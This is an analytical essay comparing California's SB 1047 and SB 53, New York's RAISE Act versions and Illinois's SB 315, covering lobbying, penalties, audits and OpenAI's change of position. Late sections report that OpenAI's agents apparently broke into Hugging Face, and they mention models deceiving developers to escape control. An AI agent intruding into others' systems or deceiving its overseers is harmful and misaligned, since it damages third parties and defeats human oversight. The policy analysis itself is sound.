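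The table compares the later New York texts and the other two laws with the final text of SB 1047 from the California Legislature. The SB 53 wording comes from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy in a database of AI laws. The Illinois column relies on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and, for penalties, on a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

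| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and over $100 million spent on training | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
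| Safety plan | Before training; must meet a standard of reasonable care and include a shutdown capability | Publish a plan and follow it | Before release, with "appropriate safeguards" | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, from 2028 |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
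| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Liability | Attorney General can sue for damages and court orders | Penalties only | Penalties and court orders | Penalties only | Penalties only |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
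| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Staff who handle safety risks | No clause | No clause | Staff who handle safety risks |

SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as the legislature passed it would have judged a developer by how dangerous its model was, but the enacted laws judge a company mainly by its own plan. Suppose a developer's plan promises two weeks of testing for whether its model can help with biological weapons, while most experts think a competent test takes three months. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have argued that two weeks fell short of reasonable care, but under SB 53 the company complies if it tests for two weeks. It may also weaken the plan later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

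Legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that the major developers already published such plans voluntarily. The law mostly makes those promises enforceable and extends them to any large developer that had not made them.

SB 53's revenue test addresses the complaint that investors made on behalf of Little Tech. A laboratory that has raised $2 billion and spent $300 million training a model, but has almost no revenue, would have had every duty under SB 1047. Under SB 53, it has to publish basic facts about its models, report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblower protections. It doesn't face the law's civil penalties, which apply only to companies above the revenue threshold.

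The penalties are small for larger companies. A first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion to train could have brought a penalty of up to $100 million under SB 1047 and $10 million under the RAISE Act as passed. SB 53 caps the penalty for such a violation at $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the law's main duties. But penalties are easier to incur under SB 53. A company can owe one for a late report, whereas SB 1047 allowed civil penalties against developers only after real harm or an imminent threat to the public, except for violations of its whistleblower rules.

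### Who removed the clauses

Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 explain little of the difference between it and SB 53, the California bill he signed. He had criticised SB 1047 for its threshold of 10^26 operations and for ignoring how customers use a system, but SB 53 has the same threshold and also ignores customers' use. The legislature addressed the smaller models that the threshold misses only with a finding that those models might need another law in the future.

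When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that a group of academics would advise him on AI rules. The group included Fei-Fei Li, whose opposition to the bill Nancy Pelosi had cited as a reason for her own. Its final report, published in June 2025, emphasised transparency and incident reporting. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, wrote in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* that the report "perhaps gave the green light" to Wiener. He had reintroduced a small part of his old bill in January, and he expanded it a month after the report came out. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) also finds key elements of the report in the law, and the legislature praised the group's principles in SB 53's findings.

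The experts' influence therefore explains the content of SB 53 better than lobbying does. But the experts were not wholly independent of the lobbying, which had helped bring about the veto, and one of their leaders had sided with the opponents in 2024.

Wiener also had second thoughts, and before the experts had reported or the super PACs existed, he chose to start again with a small bill. The California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the final bill lists three sponsors. Two of them, Economic Security California Action and Encode, had also sponsored SB 1047. The third, the Secure AI Project, took the place of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm.

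Wiener tried to keep an audit requirement. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed SB 53 in the summer of 2025, the bill still required outside audits from 2030, but the enacted text does not. It is unclear who asked for the change. Wiener may have traded the audit for Newsom's signature, or dropped it to keep the largest companies from fighting the bill.

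SB 53 lets a developer follow a federal standard for incident reports instead of the state's, but only if California has certified that the standard is at least as strict. The clause looks like a concession to OpenAI, which sent Newsom a letter in August 2025 asking him to accept federal or European safety commitments in place of compliance with the state's law. OpenAI's proposal would have covered the whole law. The letter may not have produced the clause, since a legislator who wanted to avoid duplicate reports could have thought of it too.

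Industry pressure is easier to document in New York. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* (Andrews) reports that the changes to the RAISE Act followed a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. According to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025), Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after the industry lobbied. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (Cooley, 2026) confirms that she made her signature conditional on the amendments.

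Hochul gave a different reason. She objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This is a fair criticism of a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable risk", and the replacement lists ten subjects that a company's plan must cover. But it cannot justify the lower penalties, because $10 million and $1 million are equally specific. She reportedly wanted a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The lobbying probably influenced the penalties more than the other changes.

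Governor Hochul's version of the RAISE Act was stronger than the bill the legislature passed in one respect, because it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The largest developers pay for the office, which may write rules and consider additional reporting requirements without a new act of the legislature. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) adds that the final law, although largely California's text, kept several important provisions of the original bill, including the 72-hour deadline.

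Hochul's objections cannot explain why the New York legislature removed parts of the bill between March and June 2025. The sponsors may have learned from the SB 1047 veto or given in to groups such as the American Innovators Network. The new penalties also favoured the largest companies. The legislature replaced maximum penalties of 5 percent of a developer's total training costs for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones with caps of $10 million and $30 million. The new caps were lower for any developer that had spent more than $200 million on training.

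Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual audit in almost the same words that New York's sponsors had removed, and those words follow SB 1047. All three texts require the auditor to assess a company's internal controls, "including its designation and empowerment of senior personnel". Illinois added a ban on financial interests between the auditor and the company, and on fees that depend on the result. The audit is still weaker than SB 1047's, because it checks whether a company has followed its own plan and the law's disclosure rules. But *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws.

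### Were legislators afraid?

Leading the Future and Meta's California super PAC both launched in August 2025, and their first test came on 13 September, when the California Senate gave SB 53 its final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). A year earlier, the Senate had passed the much tougher SB 1047 by 30 to 9. The super PACs had not yet attacked anybody, so senators may not have taken them seriously. The votes also suggest that narrowing the bill won over the governor but hardly any senators.

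Illinois is a better test because Leading the Future had named it as one of the first four states where it would operate, and by the spring of 2026 the group had spent months attacking Alex Bores. The state Senate nevertheless passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it by 110 to 0. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the bill sat in the Senate for a year, apparently as a placeholder, until Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first of four floor amendments on 11 May. The House passed it 16 days later. Eight Republican senators and three Republican representatives signed on as sponsors. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) then described the law approvingly to voters.

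Illinois legislators risked less by passing the bill than the votes alone suggest. The state had already held its March primaries, so a super PAC that works mainly through primaries could not punish most of them until 2028. Both chambers also voted before Bores lost on 23 June. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill about two weeks after that, but he is a billionaire and could not easily be intimidated by campaign spending.

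There seems to be no published count of catastrophic-risk bills before and after August 2025, but the bills that came up in the debate allow a rough one. In the preceding eighteen months legislators proposed at least five: two in California and one each in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. In the following sixteen months they proposed at least four: Utah's HB 286 and three Illinois bills, the rewritten SB 315, HB 4705 and SB 3312, which BillTrack50's *IL SB3312* (2026) dates to 3 February 2026. The number hardly changed, but the later bills came from two states instead of four. California and New York had already passed their laws and had less need for new bills, which accounts for part of the drop.

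In Utah, Doug Fiefia's HB 286 died in the state Senate after pressure from the White House. A letter from a Republican president is more alarming to Utah's Republican senators than a super PAC that had not threatened them. The bill is probably only delayed, because Fiefia plans to try again in 2027.

The campaigns may still have kept legislators from introducing some bills, including strict ones, and bills that were never introduced leave no record. None of the three laws bans the release of a dangerous model or makes developers pay for a catastrophe, and no sponsor has come close to restoring those clauses since 2025. But California's sponsors dropped them after Newsom's veto and before any AI super PAC existed, so the veto seems to have deterred legislators more than the money did.

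### OpenAI's change of position

In April 2026 OpenAI's main interest in state law still seemed to be protection from lawsuits. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI backed Illinois's SB 3444. The bill would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion of property damage, even if a model had helped someone make a biological weapon. These figures nearly match the definition of "critical harm" in New York's RAISE Act as passed, which was meant to prevent such disasters. Anthropic opposed SB 3444, and its spokesman Cesar Fernandez called it "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". LegiScan's summary of the law that Illinois passed the following month mentions no such immunity.

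On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). That month OpenAI and Anthropic also backed two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers with a certificate some protection in lawsuits. OpenAI had proposed a similar exchange to the federal government in March 2025.

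AB 1405 would require anyone who audits an AI system because of a state law to enrol with a state agency, pay a fee and follow accepted standards, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee in 2025. SB 53 requires no audits, so the bill would have cost frontier developers little at first. Still, Anthropic, which had asked California in 2024 to make audits optional, was backing rules for auditors by 2026.

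Three events in July 2026 could explain OpenAI's new position. Pritzker signed the Illinois law early in the month. On 11–13 July, OpenAI's agents probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's August technical report. On 23 July, sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would replace many state rules. The events fell within three weeks, so their dates alone don't show which of them influenced OpenAI.

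OpenAI had wanted national rules since at least March 2025, mainly as a way out of state ones. It first asked for them to be mandatory in September 2026. California and New York had enacted their laws by the end of 2025, and the company was still supporting a liability shield in April 2026, so state laws had not been enough to make it ask for binding duties. The attack probably was enough, because OpenAI could not easily call such risks speculative after its agents had broken into another company, and it had reason to expect investigations and harsher bills. The intrusions had nothing to do with the safety movement's campaigns and would have put pressure on OpenAI even if SB 1047 had never existed.

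Advocacy probably influenced what OpenAI asked for. A company that already had to publish safety plans in California, and would have to report incidents in New York from 2027 and hire auditors in Illinois from 2028, gave up little by accepting the same duties nationally. Without the state laws, a federal mandate would have been a new burden, and OpenAI might have offered more voluntary commitments instead. Its support for the two California bills suggests that it wanted more than to stop states from regulating.

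The Hugging Face attack also shows a drawback of narrowing the laws. Under SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed, an incident included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of catastrophe. SB 53 usually requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke this. The attack, which injured nobody, would therefore probably have been reportable under the earlier texts, but under SB 53 that would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, but SB 53 might not require a company that wanted to hide a similar attack to report it.

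### Was it a mistake to move early?

The advocates' first bill was vetoed, and it united investors and large companies that disagreed about much else. It gave opponents specific provisions to campaign against, some of which, such as the perjury penalty, were easy to ridicule. It also helped persuade OpenAI and Google to ask the White House for relief from state rules on frontier models. If Congress passes the resulting federal bill as introduced, it will override most of the states' AI safety laws but place heavier federal duties on companies.

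In return, the advocates got one law in force and two about to take effect, which the FRONTIER Act's sponsors used as a model. They also made legislators familiar with catastrophic risk from AI. Few had heard of it in 2023, but in 2026 the Illinois House voted on it without a single no. The intrusions did not affect that vote, because the legislature had finished two months before the attack on Hugging Face became public.

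If advocates had waited until the autumn of 2026 to propose their first bill, it would have had more public support. Voters would have known about agents breaking into companies, and OpenAI would have been asking for mandatory rules. But Congress would have had no state laws to copy or trade away, and nobody would have tested the wording. The industry would still have had its super PACs ready, because its donors had other reasons to found them, but the safety side's campaign organisation might not have existed, because it grew out of the earlier fights. Advocates would also have been betting that people would survive the first serious incident.

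There is a better case for a narrower first bill. If Wiener had proposed something like SB 53 in February 2024, Newsom might have signed it that year, since he later accepted the same computing threshold with milder duties. OpenAI did not oppose SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before it became law. Even Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, was open to smaller, separate bills. Advocates could also have left out the rule on identifying cloud customers and the perjury penalty without losing much, because neither is in any of the later laws.

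Two things weaken this case. First, SB 53 may have looked moderate only because companies compared it with SB 1047. A transparency bill in 2024 would have been the most demanding AI safety bill in the country, and Hendrycks believed that venture capitalists would have opposed any version. Second, SB 1047 supplied language for later bills. Illinois's audit clause comes from SB 1047 by way of the first draft of the RAISE Act, and legislators would have had no such clause to copy if the first bill had only required companies to publish plans.

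SB 1047 would have required audits from January 2026, two years before the Illinois law does. A narrower bill with an audit requirement but no release ban might have secured audits sooner. But Wiener failed to keep even a 2030 audit requirement in SB 53, which suggests that audits were hard to win in their own right.

Daniel Didech, later the House sponsor of SB 315, introduced HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly. The bill would have covered large chatbot providers as well as frontier developers and required plans for both public safety and child protection. This combination is close to the broad coalition that Rob Wiblin had asked about after the veto. Child safety groups had helped defeat the moratorium, and in December 2025 the president ordered his advisers to leave state child safety laws out of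 their proposal for preemption. A combined bill would therefore have been harder for companies to attack and for Congress to override. It might also have brought Meta into the fight sooner, since its chatbots' conversations with children were already under investigation.
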